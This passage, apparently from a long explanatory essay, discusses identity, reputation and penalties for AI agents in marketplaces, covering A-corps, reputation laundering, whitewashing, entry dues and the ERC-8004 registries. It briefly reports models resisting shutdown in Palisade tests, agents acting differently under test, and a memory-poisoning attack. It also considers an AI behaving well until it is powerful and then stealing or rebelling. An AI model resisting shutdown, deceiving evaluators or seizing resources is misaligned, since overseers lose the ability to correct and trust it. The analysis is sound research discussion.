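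Once investigators can find the responsible human, they can penalise that person, which gives other owners a reason to take care. Arbel and colleagues argue that this is not enough, because owners cannot foresee or watch everything their agents do. They compare penalising only owners to a legal system that could hold Walmart liable for an employee's killing spree but could not punish the employee, who knew the plan and could easily have stopped. Owners may also be bankrupt or out of a court's reach. In their view, AI agents will respond to penalties of their own, whether or not they are conscious, because they pursue goals and change their approach when a penalty makes it less effective.

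For such a penalty to work, each identity has to cover the agents that share a set of goals, and no others. Arbel and colleagues imagine identical twins, Anna and Betty, in a world where Anna gets the blame for whatever either does. If Betty does not care about Anna, punishing Anna will not deter Betty. If each twin is happy so long as one of them succeeds, Anna will gladly confess to Betty's crimes, and only punishing both will work.

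Finding the boundary of an agent in software is difficult. One agent may be a swarm of copies, or a team of models from different companies. Every part may change over time, and some parts exist for only a few minutes. Somebody can copy an agent's weights with or without its memory. Outsiders cannot read an agent's goals from its weights, so they have to infer them from its behaviour, which can be misleading.

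Arbel and colleagues cite one hint about where some models draw the boundary of their own identity. In tests by Palisade Research, models that already resisted being switched off did so more often after reading that the computer held their only copy. This may mean that they count copies as themselves, though they may just have reacted to more dramatic wording.

### The algorithmic corporation

Arbel and colleagues propose that the law create a new kind of company, the "algorithmic corporation" or A-corp, which humans would own and AI systems would run. AI agents would organise themselves inside it, so nobody would have to work out where each agent begins and ends. An A-corp could own property, make contracts, sue and be sued. Its owners would have to disclose who they are, and a change of ownership would take effect only once it was on the public record.

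The A-corp acts through digital keys. At the start, a managing AI receives a master key that lets it spend the company's money and sign its contracts. It can issue narrower tokens to other AI systems, for example letting one inspect network settings and another spend up to $100. A counterparty checks each token against a public registry and does not need to know which copy of which model is using it. Anything done with a valid token counts as the A-corp's act, so the company cannot blame a rogue sub-agent.

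This provides thin identity, because investigators can trace a token to the master key, the company and its owners. The owners have limited liability, so they normally lose only what they put in. Courts could hold owners personally liable if they underfunded the company, mixed its funds with their own, used it to hide fraud, or ordered the wrongdoing themselves.

The argument for thick identity is more speculative. An AI agent needs resources, above all computing power, to pursue any goal, and the A-corp holds them. If a managing AI gives wide powers to a system with different goals, that system may spend the A-corp's money on those goals, and the managing AI cannot go to court to get it back. The managing AI therefore has reason to give wide powers only to systems that share its goals.

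Suppose the managing AI has instructions to book a flight to Istanbul, and a copy of it has instructions to book one to Copenhagen. The manager might let the copy compare taxi prices but not buy the plane ticket. Managers will sometimes misjudge what to delegate, and Arbel and colleagues expect A-corps whose members have conflicting goals to waste their money and fail. Each surviving A-corp would act as though it had one coherent set of goals. A fine would then set back those goals, and the systems with the most control over the A-corp would have the most reason to avoid it.

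This is a prediction about a kind of company that does not yet exist, and parts of it seem stronger than others. Control of money gives the managing AI a reason to limit what its sub-agents can do, as it does in human firms. But this kind of selection favours companies that act coherently, and those can include dishonest ones. An AI with a single short task may also care little about what the company can afford next month. A fine can take no more than the company has, so a large enough theft is still profitable unless the law can also reach the company's owners. Arbel and colleagues note that owners might withdraw all the assets as dividends and wind the company up, which would leave even less to forfeit.

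They answer three objections. The first is that they treat software as if it had human desires. They reply that they mean only that AI agents behave in ways that tend to bring about particular results, which is enough for incentives to work.

Another objection is that an AI might behave well until it is powerful enough to do serious harm, and that owning assets would help it get there. Arbel and colleagues respond that such an AI would seek resources anyway, and that courts can watch and confiscate resources held by an A-corp. Lawful income would also make rebellion less attractive, and other A-corps that profit from trade would have reason to resist a rogue one. This response is fair if the alternative is AI systems gathering resources covertly. It doesn't remove the danger of one very large final theft, because courts can confiscate assets only after the theft, and only if they can still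 enforce their orders.

Critics may also fear that A-corps would come to own much of the economy and leave humans with little power. Arbel and colleagues reply that AI will take over much economic activity anyway, and that without A-corps the gains may go to a few technology companies. Governments could tax A-corps, share out the proceeds and bar them from critical sectors. This reply depends on humans keeping enough political power to impose such measures. Arbel and colleagues do not expect voluntary adoption to be enough and want the law to require registration eventually.

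### The case that AI agents cannot ground a reputation

Hu and colleagues think that giving agents better names doesn't address the problem. They liken rating an agent to giving a credit score to a person with dissociative identity disorder, in which distinct personality states share one body and may not share memories. The score is attached to a name, but different actors may use that name on different days. They list eight things a reputation needs and argue that language-model agents lack the basis for them.

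| What reputation needs | Why Hu and colleagues think agents fall short |
|---|---|
| Persistent identity: the rated party lasts from one dealing to the next | The registered name stays while everything behind it can change |
| Behavioural continuity: past conduct predicts future conduct | A new prompt, a model update or even a long conversation can alter behaviour |
| Iteration: the same party keeps dealing | The operator may replace the agent between dealings |
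| Memory: the party and its community both remember | Experience does not change the model's weights, and people can wipe or corrupt its stored notes |
| Observability: others can see what the party does | An agent may behave well under test and differently elsewhere |
| Sensitivity to sanctions: a bad name hurts | The agent feels no loss, and a reset removes any lesson from its context |
| Costly identity: a new name is expensive | A fresh copy takes seconds to start |
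| Social learning: others see the penalty and adjust | Agents in separate sessions do not learn from one another's punishment |

They trace these failures to four features of the technology. An agent is an assembly of replaceable parts, so it has no fixed boundary. Its character is adjustable. In one experiment they cite, assigning a persona to a model made its output up to six times as toxic. Its memory is detachable, and one attack planted false memories through ordinary queries with a 98.2 percent success rate. Anyone with access can also easily copy or discard the agent.

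From this Hu and colleagues conclude that reputation breaks down in four ways. Buyers cannot identify what they are rating or predict what it will do next. The score stops being a credible sign of trustworthiness, and punishment cannot reform the agent. They describe three ways for an operator to launder a record:

- *Config-swap laundering*: the operator replaces the model, prompt or tools and keeps the good name.
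- *Clean-slate laundering*: the operator drops a bad name and starts a fresh copy.
- *Fork laundering*: somebody copies a trusted agent, modifies it and trades on its resemblance to the original.

An agent can build a good record within hours by completing many small jobs at machine speed, then exploit that record on one large job. If an attacker hijacks a well-rated agent, its high rating helps the attack spread. Hu and colleagues therefore consider a reputation score worse than useless, because it encourages users to hand over more important work and diverts attention from the operators whom regulators could hold to account.

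Hu and colleagues would constrain agents in advance. An agent's identity would be cryptographically linked to its exact configuration, and changing that configuration would trigger a new evaluation and reset the agent's reputation. While the agent works, software would compare its actions with a declared specification and restrict or stop it if it strays. Hu and colleagues leave open how large a change must be to trigger a reset. If every change did, an agent that saves a note to its memory after each job would never build up a record.

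### Penalties that work without feelings

One reply is that the penalty can deter the agent's owner. Hu and colleagues accept this for today's commercial services, which have identifiable operators, and say that corporate reputation works because shareholders, executives and employees bear the losses. But they worry about future agents. When agents delegate to other agents, the human at the top of the chain may be blamed for acts that nobody could realistically control. Some agents may have no human behind them at all, such as abandoned agents that keep running or agents that fund themselves from a cryptocurrency wallet.

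When an agent has an operator, the calculation for the data-cleaning market applies unchanged, because the operator gains or loses the money. It therefore doesn't matter whether the software cares about its reputation.

Penalties on the operator are less effective against cheating that the operator did not choose. Suppose an unsupervised agent cheats on 5 percent of jobs at random, and buyers always find out and leave. The business is then worth about 86 instead of 100, so the operator would pay up to about 1.38 a job for supervision that prevents the cheating. It would refuse supervision costing 2 a job, even though the cheating costs buyers an average of 3. Making the operator refund cheated buyers would close the gap between its incentive to prevent cheating and the buyers' loss.

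Penalties can also work through selection, even on agents that feel nothing, as with the rules in Nowak and Sigmund's simulations. Buyers could stop using AI agents that cheat, and operators could drop models that lose them customers. If 20 of 100 providers cheat on every job, and buyers catch and exclude half of the remaining cheats each round, an average of fewer than one cheat will be left after five rounds.

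If excluded cheats can return at once under new names, there will still be 20 cheats. Selection also works only on conduct that buyers notice, so it does not remove an agent that behaves well on small jobs and waits to cheat on a large one.

Hu and colleagues are therefore right that a score attached only to an agent's name is a poor basis for trust. Their claim that reputation cannot apply to AI agents at all is less convincing, because an owner can supply the lasting identity, memory and sensitivity to loss that the software lacks, and can learn from what happens to competitors. Even with an owner, though, new names are still easy to get, and an agent's past results are less predictive once its configuration changes. Agents with no owner are a harder case, and trust in them has to rest mainly on a stake or a limit on what they can access.

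### Selling and lending a name

An owner can also sell a good name. Suppose the owner of the data-cleaning business wants to retire. An honest buyer could earn 100 under the name and would pay up to that much for it. A buyer who plans to cheat on one job and disappear would pay no more than 60, so the honest buyer can outbid the cheat. The retiring owner also has a reason not to cheat on the last job, because a bad mark would destroy the name's sale price.

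A thief can outbid every honest buyer for an agent's name if the name gives access to a large sum, such as a client's account holding 500. Marketplaces can reduce this risk by announcing changes of ownership and lowering the agent's limits until the new owner has a record. The public recording that Arbel and colleagues want for A-corps would make this easier. But if clients treat the new owner as a complete stranger, the name loses its resale value, and an owner who plans to retire loses that reason to stay honest.

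Private transfers are harder to spot. An owner can sell an account by handing over its password or signing key, but may keep a copy and go on using it. Chan and colleagues expect users to hesitate before lending an identifier, because the borrower could damage its record. They also note that a user can buy something under a good identifier and pass it on, as an adult can buy alcohol for a child. Some designers propose tokens that cannot be transferred. Hu and colleagues object that the operator can still replace the model, prompt, tools and memory behind such a token.

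### The same name with a new model

Suppose a data-cleaning agent has completed 1,000 jobs with 29 failures. Its operator then replaces the model to save money but keeps the name, prompt and memory. What should happen to the agent's reputation score?

Kang, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition*, tested how changing the model behind an agent affects its conduct. They gave three models the same persona, rules and memories of having resisted pressure to cut corners. Each model then answered 96 multiple-choice compliance problems from 12 regulated fields. After its first answer to each problem, the model was challenged and made a final choice, and another model judged whether that choice followed the rules. The experiment had 5,760 runs, including repeats and comparison conditions.

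Google's Gemma complied in 97.1 percent of runs, DeepSeek's model in 94.5 percent and Zhipu's GLM in 93.8 percent. Restarting the same model changed its rate by less than one percentage point. Gemma differed from GLM by 3.3 points and from DeepSeek by 2.5 points, and both differences were statistically significant. The 0.7-point difference between GLM and DeepSeek could be noise.

The evidence for the 2.5-point difference is weak, because its confidence interval starts at 0.1 and Kang and colleagues did not correct for multiple comparisons. The result for GLM and DeepSeek does not establish that they behave alike either, since a difference of up to 3.5 points would also fit the data. Still, the experiment gives good reason not to assume that an agent will behave the same after its model changes. The persona and memories raised Gemma's compliance by 5.8 points and had no clear effect on the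 other two models. Adding a message that the agent's identity and values were unchanged after an update made no clear difference to any of the three.

Asking the new model about its intentions would not have helped either, because in every run it promised strong or absolute compliance before it saw the problem.

Suppose the data-cleaning agent moves from a model that fails 2.9 percent of the time to one that fails 6.2 percent, the rates for Gemma and GLM. If the marketplace keeps one running score, the old record hides much of the increase. Even after another 1,000 jobs, the displayed failure rate would be only 4.55 percent. A complete reset would avoid this, but honest operators would lose their records whenever they upgraded, and dishonest ones could erase complaints by switching models.

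A better rule is to split the record. Proven fraud, unpaid refunds and any stake should stay with the owner, whatever model the agent uses. Results that depend on the quality of the work should stay visible under the old configuration but count for much less in the current score. For example, the marketplace could count the 1,000 old jobs as 50. If the new model then fails 6 of its first 100 jobs, the estimated failure rate is about 5.0 percent, which is much closer to the truth than the 3.2 percent from a simple running score. The marketplace should also reduce how much money and data the agent can access until more results arrive.

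The operator could use testing to restore some of the old record's weight. Following the method of Kang and colleagues, a tester would run the old model twice on a realistic set of jobs to measure how much its behaviour normally varies, then run the new model on the same jobs and compare the two models' behaviour. The set has to be large enough to detect a difference that buyers would care about.

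This depends on the marketplace knowing when an operator switches models. An operator that hides a deliberate change should receive a mark for misconduct, even if the new model works well. Otherwise, an operator that switches to a worse model would face no extra penalty for hiding it. Operators that rent a model may not know when its developer updates it, so the developer would have to announce updates or the marketplace would have to repeat the tests at intervals.

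## Setting the terms on which newcomers enter

A record of misconduct does little harm to an operator that can drop its name and return under a new one. Economists call this whitewashing, and open registries make it easy because anyone can register an agent. *AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) reports more than 550,000 agent identities on blockchain-based markets by October 2026.

Whitewashing also makes honest newcomers look bad. Suppose a market has 100 honest providers, and each round ten of them leave and ten new ones join. It also has 20 cheats that change their names after every job. Cheats are then one in six of all providers, but two in three of those with a new name. A buyer who can't tell them apart has good reason to avoid all 30 providers with new names.

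Friedman and Resnick describe an online support group for parents of premature babies, with about 400 members. A girl who said she was 15 deceived the group for months. Members then agreed to let a coordinator check that they were parents of premature babies, and the atmosphere of suspicion put some newcomers off.

### Paying dues

In Friedman and Resnick's model, randomly paired players can cooperate fully if their names are fixed. In the published version of their paper, from 2001, Friedman and Resnick calculate how much cooperation survives when players can change names at no cost and nobody can tell a renamed player from a newcomer. As before, a player who exploits a cooperator gets 1 more than by cooperating, and the victim loses 2. After each period, a share α of the players leaves and the same number of new players arrives. Players don't know in advance which period will be their last.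 Each action has a small chance of going wrong by accident, and each player has the same small chance of losing its name.

If players never defected by accident, everyone could cooperate under the threat that a single defection by anybody would make everybody defect forever. But when accidents happen, the first one ends cooperation permanently, as would a single malicious player.

Friedman and Resnick's alternative is a rule they call "paying your dues". Among players in good standing, veterans cooperate with veterans and newcomers with newcomers. When a veteran meets a newcomer, the newcomer cooperates and the veteran sometimes defects. If a player breaks the rule, others always defect against it under its old name, so it takes a new name and pays dues again.

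Veterans have to collect dues just often enough to deter cheating. A cheat gains 1 now. With probability 1 − α it is still around next period, as a newcomer. If veterans are collecting dues that period, it earns 2 less than before when it meets a veteran, and 1 less when it meets another newcomer, from whom it can no longer collect. In a large population with few accidents, the average loss is 2(1 − α) + α, or 2 − α. The probability q of collecting dues must therefore be at least

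q = 1 / [(1 − α)(2 − α)].

If a tenth of the players leave each period (α = 0.1), q is about 58 percent. Each collection lowers the pair's combined payoff from 2 to 1, and the average payoff in the population falls from 1 to 1 − α/(2 − α), or about 0.95. Over an average stay of ten periods, each player loses about half a unit of payoff because names are free.

Friedman and Resnick prove that no equilibrium does significantly better. If fewer than 30 percent of players leave each period, any given higher average payoff is unattainable once accidents are rare enough and the population is large enough that many still happen every period. In such a population, one deliberate defection among many accidental ones hardly changes how players treat the next newcomers, so cheating is deterred only if newcomers generally do worse than veterans. Having veterans defect against newcomers creates that gap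 with the least waste, because part of what the newcomer loses goes to the veteran. Starting newcomers on small stakes wastes more, because nobody gains what they lose.

The theorem assumes that records are public, complete and accurate, that partners meet at random, and that everyone has the same payoffs. It also assumes that nobody can sell a name and that no central authority punishes cheats. Buyers of AI services choose their providers and can't fully trust the records, so the loss of about 5 percent is not a reliable estimate for them. The reasoning behind it applies more generally. If names are free, cheats who start again under a new name have to lose at least as much by doing so as they gained by cheating.

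Human traders seem to have worked out something similar for themselves. Some eBay sellers waited for a new buyer's cheque to clear before sending the goods, but sent them to established buyers immediately. When people traded cards for the game Magic, the trader without a reputation had to send first.

### Punishment without names

Dues require a public record. Kandori (1992), in *Social Norms and Community Enforcement*, showed that a community can sometimes sustain cooperation without one, even when each member knows only what has happened to it. Pei (2023), in *Lecture 16*, explains the mechanism. Everyone starts by cooperating, and anyone who meets a defection defects against everybody from then on. Defection therefore spreads from the cheat's victim to others and eventually back to the cheat, so a sufficiently patient player never defects first.

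Victims have to pass the defection on, but a player who has just met the first defection may prefer to keep cooperating to slow its spread. Kandori's result holds if the loss from being exploited is so large that no victim would risk cooperating, but Pei notes that the required loss becomes implausibly large as the community grows.

*Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Anonymous Random Matching* (Ellison, 1994) removed this requirement. In one version, a public random draw after each period can grant an amnesty that returns everyone to cooperation. Ellison set the chance of amnesty so that the punishment is only just enough to deter a first defection. Once defection has begun to spread, a victim gains less by continuing to cooperate, because others are spreading it anyway. Ellison found that this works in any prisoner's dilemma if players are patient enough, and that it still works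 with small amounts of noise.

But the noise has to be small relative to the population. If one action in 10,000 goes wrong, about 99 percent of rounds in a community of 100 pass without an accident. In a market of 100,000 agents, an average round has ten accidents, and only about one round in 22,000 has none. An amnesty would hardly take effect before the next accident set off the punishment again. Friedman and Resnick think large populations with a steady error rate are the relevant case for the internet, and they cite Friedman's result that anonymous cooperation disappears entirely in that case.

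Agents that always cheat are a further problem. In *A Few Bad Apples Spoil the Barrel*, Sugaya and Wolitzky (2020) consider anonymous players who each have some independent chance of being a "bad type" that defects every time. They prove that as the population grows, the ordinary players almost always defect too, however patient they are. An ordinary player who starts defecting every time makes the population look as though it had one more bad type, which is hard to notice because nobody knows how many there are. On their scale from 0 to 1, the detectability of such a switch is about 0.37 when players expect one bad type and about 0.04 when they expect 100.

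Spreading defection is also badly suited to buying and selling. In the data-cleaning market, a buyer who has paid 60 for bad work has little reason to think the next provider is bad too, so refusing to buy would only mean missing a good deal. Pei describes a later construction by Deb and González-Díaz that avoids this problem, but no marketplace could sensibly adopt it, because it includes a long phase in which every seller does poor work and buyers keep trusting them.

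Kandori's other main result, which is more useful here, is that any mutually beneficial outcome becomes possible if each member carries a label, such as a reputation, membership or licence, and the community updates it systematically.

### What a newcomer has to give up

In the data-cleaning market, an established honest business is worth 100. A cheat takes 60 and starts again next round as a newcomer. If N is the value of starting as a newcomer, cheating doesn't pay as long as

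60 + 0.9N ≤ 100,

so N can be at most 44.4. The terms of entry must therefore cost a newcomer at least 55.6 in present value. The table shows three ways to do this.

| Terms for newcomers | Value of starting | Who gets what the newcomer gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Eight rounds without earning anything | 43 | Nobody, if the newcomer sits idle |
| One job done properly for free | 40 | The first customer |
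| An entry fee of 56 | 44 | Whoever collects the fee |

Seven idle rounds would be too few, because the cheat would get 60 plus 0.9⁸ × 100, or about 103. With eight, the second term falls to 0.9⁹ × 100, or about 39, so cheating yields slightly less than 100.

If providers discount the future only because a tenth of them leave each round, about 57 percent of all providers would be waiting idly at any time. This waste is much larger than in Friedman and Resnick's example because cheating here gains a provider half the value of an honest business, compared with a tenth in their example.

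Waiting is also easy to get round. An operator can register a spare name every round, so that it always has one that is eight rounds old. Gatta and colleagues point out that where identities are cheap, one entity may be able to run many agents at once. With a fee, the operator has to pay again for each name. With a free job, it has to work again for each name, unless the customer is one of its own Sybil identities (many identities secretly run by one party).

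Newcomers should not receive money in advance, even at a discount. If buyers prepaid them only the cost price of 50, a cheat could collect 50 every round under a new name, which is worth 500 in total.

A waiting period excludes honest providers that plan to stay for only a few rounds or have no savings to live on while they wait, and a flat fee excludes small providers. A provider that charges 6 for jobs that cost it 5 has a business worth 10, so it can't afford a fee of 56, although a fee of 5.6 would keep it honest. A provider ten times the usual size, charging 600, would willingly pay 56 to cheat and return, and deterring it would take a fee of 556. An eight-round wait takes the same share of each provider's business.

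Friedman and Resnick find the same problem when people differ in wealth. In their example, losing a unit of money matters a hundredth as much to a rich player as to a poor one, so a fee has to be about 111 to deter the rich player, while taking part is worth only about 10 to the poor one. Sharing the fees among existing players would return some of the money, but it would also pay people to stay after they had lost interest, and those who left early would not get their fee back. One advantage of an entry fee over a stake is that nobody has to judge whether misconduct took place.

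Zhang and colleagues make the fee proportional to the trust a newcomer wants. In their design, a buyer can pay a provider only through a chain of trust links, each with a spending limit. A new provider buys its first link from a trusted starting account for a non-refundable fee equal to that link's limit. A provider that pays 60 can take one prepaid job of 60, and it gains nothing if it cheats on that job. Extra names don't help, because each needs its own fee.

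This protects buyers better at the start than later. A satisfied buyer frees the original limit for reuse and adds a new link worth as much as the buyer paid. After one good job, the data cleaner could hold prepaid orders worth 120, which is more than its honest business is worth. The design still caps buyers' total losses, but a provider can gain by doing one job well and then cheating on two.

A newcomer also has to find a first customer. *Anduin* (2026), a rating system based on records of who has paid whom, does not rate a new provider until at least one buyer with a connected payment history has used that provider. A newcomer may have to offer a cheap or free first job, even where no rule requires one.

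### One identity per person

Friedman and Resnick prefer a remedy that places almost no burden on honest newcomers. An intermediary issues each person at most one "once-in-a-lifetime" identifier for a given arena, such as a marketplace. Players trust the holder of such an identifier until that holder misbehaves, and defect against anyone using an ordinary name. Honest players lose nothing by committing to one name, so everyone does, and everyone cooperates except by accident. The scheme works whether players are rich or poor.

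The intermediary does not need to know which name belongs to whom. Friedman and Resnick explain the cryptography by analogy with an envelope. The applicant writes a new name on a letter, seals it in an envelope with a sheet of carbon paper, and signs the outside. The intermediary checks that this person has not applied before and signs the envelope, and the carbon paper copies its signature onto the letter. The applicant then has a certified name that the intermediary has never seen. The applicant should wait a while before using the name, because the timing could otherwise reveal whose it is.

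Somebody also has to decide how wide an arena is. In a wider arena, a bad reputation affects more of its owner's dealings, but using a single name also links activities that people may want to keep apart. Friedman and Resnick give the example of a trader who sells both sex toys and children's toys.

Adler, Hitzig and colleagues (2024), in *Personhood credentials*, propose a similar tool for the whole internet. A personhood credential proves that its holder is a real person without revealing which one. Each issuer gives a person at most one, after a check that relies on something offline, such as a passport or a visit in person. The holder has a different pseudonym at each service, and the services and issuers can't link these pseudonyms even by working together. A service can still recognise the credential if someone it has banned tries to sign up again.

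With such a credential, the data-cleaning market could drop the eight-round wait for real newcomers and instead suspend cheats for eight rounds, because a cheat couldn't return sooner under another name.

The two proposals differ on who should issue the identities. Friedman and Resnick want one intermediary per arena, perhaps chosen by auction, since competing intermediaries would not know whom the others had already certified. Adler and colleagues want several issuers, so that no single body controls access. They accept that a person may then hold several credentials, because their main concern is large-scale deception and a few accounts per person pose no great danger of that.

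Accepting credentials from more than one issuer is dangerous in a marketplace that trusts newcomers. If the data-cleaning market accepts two issuers, a provider can make 60 by cheating under the first credential and 90 by working honestly under the second, for a total of 150. With five issuers, it can cheat four times before it has only one credential left to protect. The marketplace would have to accept only one issuer or charge newcomers dues after all.

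People may also lend or sell their credentials. Adler and colleagues expect "authentication farms" to appear wherever a service lets one credential open unlimited accounts. People in these farms would verify themselves and then hand the accounts to AI systems. Adler and colleagues recommend limits on use, expiry dates and regular re-checks. The cost of a borrowed credential acts as an entry fee, so whitewashing is profitable in the data-cleaning market if that cost is less than about 56. Companies need some other form of registration, because these credentials are only for people.

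### One person, many agents

Limiting each person to one account doesn't determine how many agents that person may run. *AI Identity* (2026) notes that one agent configuration may run as thousands of instances at once. According to *Toward Web 4.0* (2026), proof-of-personhood schemes were built to guarantee one account per person, but an agent's uniqueness would have to be defined by its model, operator and claimed abilities.

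Existing designs differ in whether each agent has its own record. Zhang and colleagues let one client register many agents, each with a separate record. *Anduin* treats each wallet as one party, so agents that share a wallet have a mixed history, and it suggests giving each agent its own key. Separate records are more useful to buyers, since one owner's agents may differ in quality. But if the owner can replace an agent that has a bad record, the personhood credential behind it does not deter bad behaviour.

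One answer is to limit how many agents each person can have. Adler and colleagues imagine a company that makes interactive video avatars and limits how many each person can authorise across all their accounts. Suppose the data-cleaning marketplace allows each person 20 agents, and an owner whose agent cheats can't replace it for eight rounds. The owner then loses as much per cheat as a provider with a single agent would, even if all 20 cheat at once.

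The marketplace could instead exclude the owner and all 20 agents after a single cheat. An owner who cheats would then risk losing a business worth 2,000, but the rule is harsh if records contain mistakes. If the marketplace wrongly flags each agent once in 100 rounds, an honest owner of 20 agents has an 18 percent chance of exclusion in every round. It seems better to reserve total exclusion for fraud that the owner demonstrably planned.

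### Clearing old records

If eight rounds of suspension are enough to deter a cheat, the marketplace can let the cheat back in afterwards. However, in *Intergroup cooperation and reputation for honesty in an OLG framework*, a working paper from the Toulouse School of Economics, Li and Lukyanov (2025) conclude that giving cheats a chance of a cleared record never increases cooperation in their model. Each player lives for two periods and meets a different partner in each. Some players are honest by nature and cooperate with anyone who has a clean record, while the rest are self-interested. A player who defects against a cooperator carries a public stigma into the second period. A chance that the stigma disappears reduces the penalty for defecting and leaves the reward for cooperating unchanged.

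They state this for every equilibrium, which goes slightly too far. Suppose exploiting a partner yields three times as much as mutual cooperation, and 60 percent of players are honest by nature. The model then has three equilibria. In the middle one, the model's equations show that a 10 percent chance of erasure raises the share of self-interested young players who cooperate from 37.5 percent to about 92 percent. That equilibrium is unstable, because a small change in expectations would move players away from it, so the exception probably matters little in practice.

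More importantly, the model leaves out the main reasons for clearing a record, which are to protect players from mistaken stigmas and to let defectors reform. Every stigma in the model marks a real defection, and a self-interested player whose record is cleared has only one period left, in which it will defect anyway.

When honest agents are sometimes punished by mistake, a temporary suspension can be modestly better than permanent exclusion. Suppose the data-cleaning marketplace catches every cheat but also wrongly flags 1 percent of honest jobs. An honest business is then worth about 92 instead of 100 under permanent exclusion, and about 95 under a nine-round suspension. Nine rounds still make cheating unprofitable, but eight are no longer quite enough, because the cheat has a less valuable business to lose.

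Clearing a cheat's record early weakens deterrence, as Li and Lukyanov argue. If the marketplace makes no mistakes and clears cheats' records at random, the chance of clearing can be at most about 7 percent per round before cheats earn more than honest providers. At 10 percent, a cheat would earn about 107 in total, more than an honest provider.

All of this works only if a provider can't change its name. If it can, a penalty attached only to the name can't be harsher than the terms offered to newcomers. For example, if names are free and newcomers wait eight rounds, a provider facing a twenty-round suspension will take a new name and wait eight rounds instead.

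## Building a record of conduct that is hard to fake

A name that is hard to replace helps buyers only if the record attached to it is accurate. A provider can use Sybil identities to praise itself, and a competitor can use them to leave false complaints. Whoever designs the record must decide who may give feedback, what evidence reviewers must supply, how to combine their ratings, and how much money a good score may give an agent access to. ERC-8004, the Ethereum standard for agent registries, is a useful test case because it leaves most of these decisions open and its data are public.

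### The three registries of ERC-8004

The first draft of *ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025) proposed three registries, each a program on a blockchain that anyone can use.

- The Identity Registry gives an agent a number and links it to a file that describes the agent and lists the addresses where others can reach its services.
- The Reputation Registry stores feedback about the agent.
- The Validation Registry lets an agent ask an independent party to check a piece of work, for example by running the job again, and stores the result.

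Buyers would probably learn more from independent checks than from customers' opinions. But Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, found no Validation Registry in operation on the main networks, and Base's *ERC-8004 Agent Registry* page lists only the other two registries. Buyers have therefore had to rely on feedback.

Xiong and colleagues collected all 173,473 registrations and every feedback record on three blockchains (Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain and Base) from the standard's launch in early 2026 to May 13, 2026. They also downloaded the files that these records linked to and compared the feedback with payments.

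| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file that declares a service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Feedback records | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Reviewers flagged as Sybils | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Feedback from flagged reviewers | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Rated agents with no feedback left after its removal | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
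| Median cost of submitting one rating | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

Only about 7 percent of registered agents had a valid file that declared a service. The study's summary describes these services as live, but its classification required only that the file list a service, so the share of agents that worked may be lower. On Ethereum, 53 percent of registrations had no file at all. On BNB Smart Chain, most agents had a valid file, but more than 49,000 registrations, nearly all on that chain, used the same template describing a trading agent.

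A registration can be empty for honest reasons. Some platforms register identities in bulk and hand them out to users, and an owner may reserve a name before launching an agent. But the number of registrations is a poor measure of how many agents are available for work, and an old registration date is weak evidence of experience.

Other studies of Ethereum reached similar conclusions. OB-David, in *Does ERC-8004 Form an Agent-to-Agent Trust Network?*, found that about 95 percent of agents had no recorded clients by June 9, 2026, and that registered agents rarely rated one another. *From Agent Identity to Agent Economy* (2026) found that a few clients left much of the feedback. A reader commenting on OB-David's study objected that agents may do much of their work off the blockchain. That could explain the missing clients, but it doesn't make the existing records more reliable.

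### Who may give feedback

In the first draft of ERC-8004, an agent that accepted a task authorised its client to give feedback. A later draft on Ethereum's standards site required a signed authorisation, but warned that this would only partly prevent spam. The contracts now in use don't require one. According to Xiong and colleagues, any account can rate any agent, except that owners and the operators they have authorised can't rate their own agents.

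If providers choose who may rate them, they can authorise their own Sybils and refuse a customer they plan to cheat. If anyone may rate, a cheated customer can always complain, but so can a competitor that has never used the service. The ban on rating one's own agent does little, because an owner can rate it from another account.

A better rule is for the payment itself to create the right to give feedback, so that neither side can withhold that right. In AgentValve, the payment system designed by Zhang and colleagues, each payment produces a receipt, and only the buyer and the provider named on it can give feedback. This keeps out feedback from outsiders, but not from a provider that buys from itself through another account.

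*The Sybil Attack* (Douceur, 2002) showed that without a logically centralised authority to certify identities, one party can always pose as many different parties, except under extreme and unrealistic assumptions. An authority is logically centralised if all identities ultimately depend on it for certification, even if it runs on many computers.

The exceptions require all participants to have similar resources and to coordinate closely so that they can be tested at the same time. Suppose a network admits any account that solves a puzzle, and each puzzle takes one computer a minute. A company with 100 computers can solve 100 puzzles at once and pass as 100 parties. If the network tests accounts at different times, even a single computer can pass as many parties by solving one puzzle after another.

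A marketplace needs either somebody to certify reviewers or a record that stays useful even when many reviewers are fake. Charging for each new name makes fake reviewers more expensive but does not prevent them.

### Proof that a dealing took place

A feedback record in ERC-8004 can link to a file containing proof of payment, but the contract doesn't require or check this proof. Xiong and colleagues found that between 98.7 and 100 percent of records on each chain had neither proof of payment nor a reference to a specific task.

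Some reviewers might have been real customers who did not attach proof. The researchers therefore checked whether reviewers on Base had ever sent the kind of digital-dollar transfer that x402 uses. Only 6.2 percent had, and they wrote 5.1 percent of the feedback. This check could overcount real customers, because it included reviewers who had paid someone but never the agent they rated. It could also undercount them, because it missed customers who had paid in some other way or from a different account.

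Xiong and colleagues recommend tying each rating to a payment or task that others can verify. To confirm a payment, the contract would have to check that the money reached the rated agent's registered wallet before the reviewer gave the rating. Escrow makes this difficult. Of 669 Base records with a traceable payment code, 668 referred to payments into the same escrow account, which later paid providers at addresses other than their registered wallets. The escrow service would have to report which payment belonged to which job.

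Even a verified payment does not prove that the buyer and seller are independent. In the data-cleaning market, a provider could use a second account to buy its own service for 60. The 60 would come back to it, so a five-star review backed by a real payment would cost only the transaction fees. With a marketplace fee of 2 percent, each review would cost 1.20, and 50 would cost 60.

A payment also doesn't show whether the service was good. Requiring a payment behind each review is still worthwhile, because it excludes reviewers who have paid nothing and gives the marketplace a basis for making fake reviews expensive.

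### Combining ratings

Before combining ratings, a marketplace has to check that they measure the same thing on the same scale. ERC-8004 lets reviewers attach any label to a number and does not fix a scale. On Base, the numbers included 732 revenue figures, which averaged about 1,640. Even ratings with the same label can differ in scale. Some reviewers on Ethereum used "review" for marks out of 5 and others for marks out of 100. If one satisfied customer gives 4 out of 5 and another gives 86 out of 100, the raw numbers average 45, which looks like a poor score out of 100.

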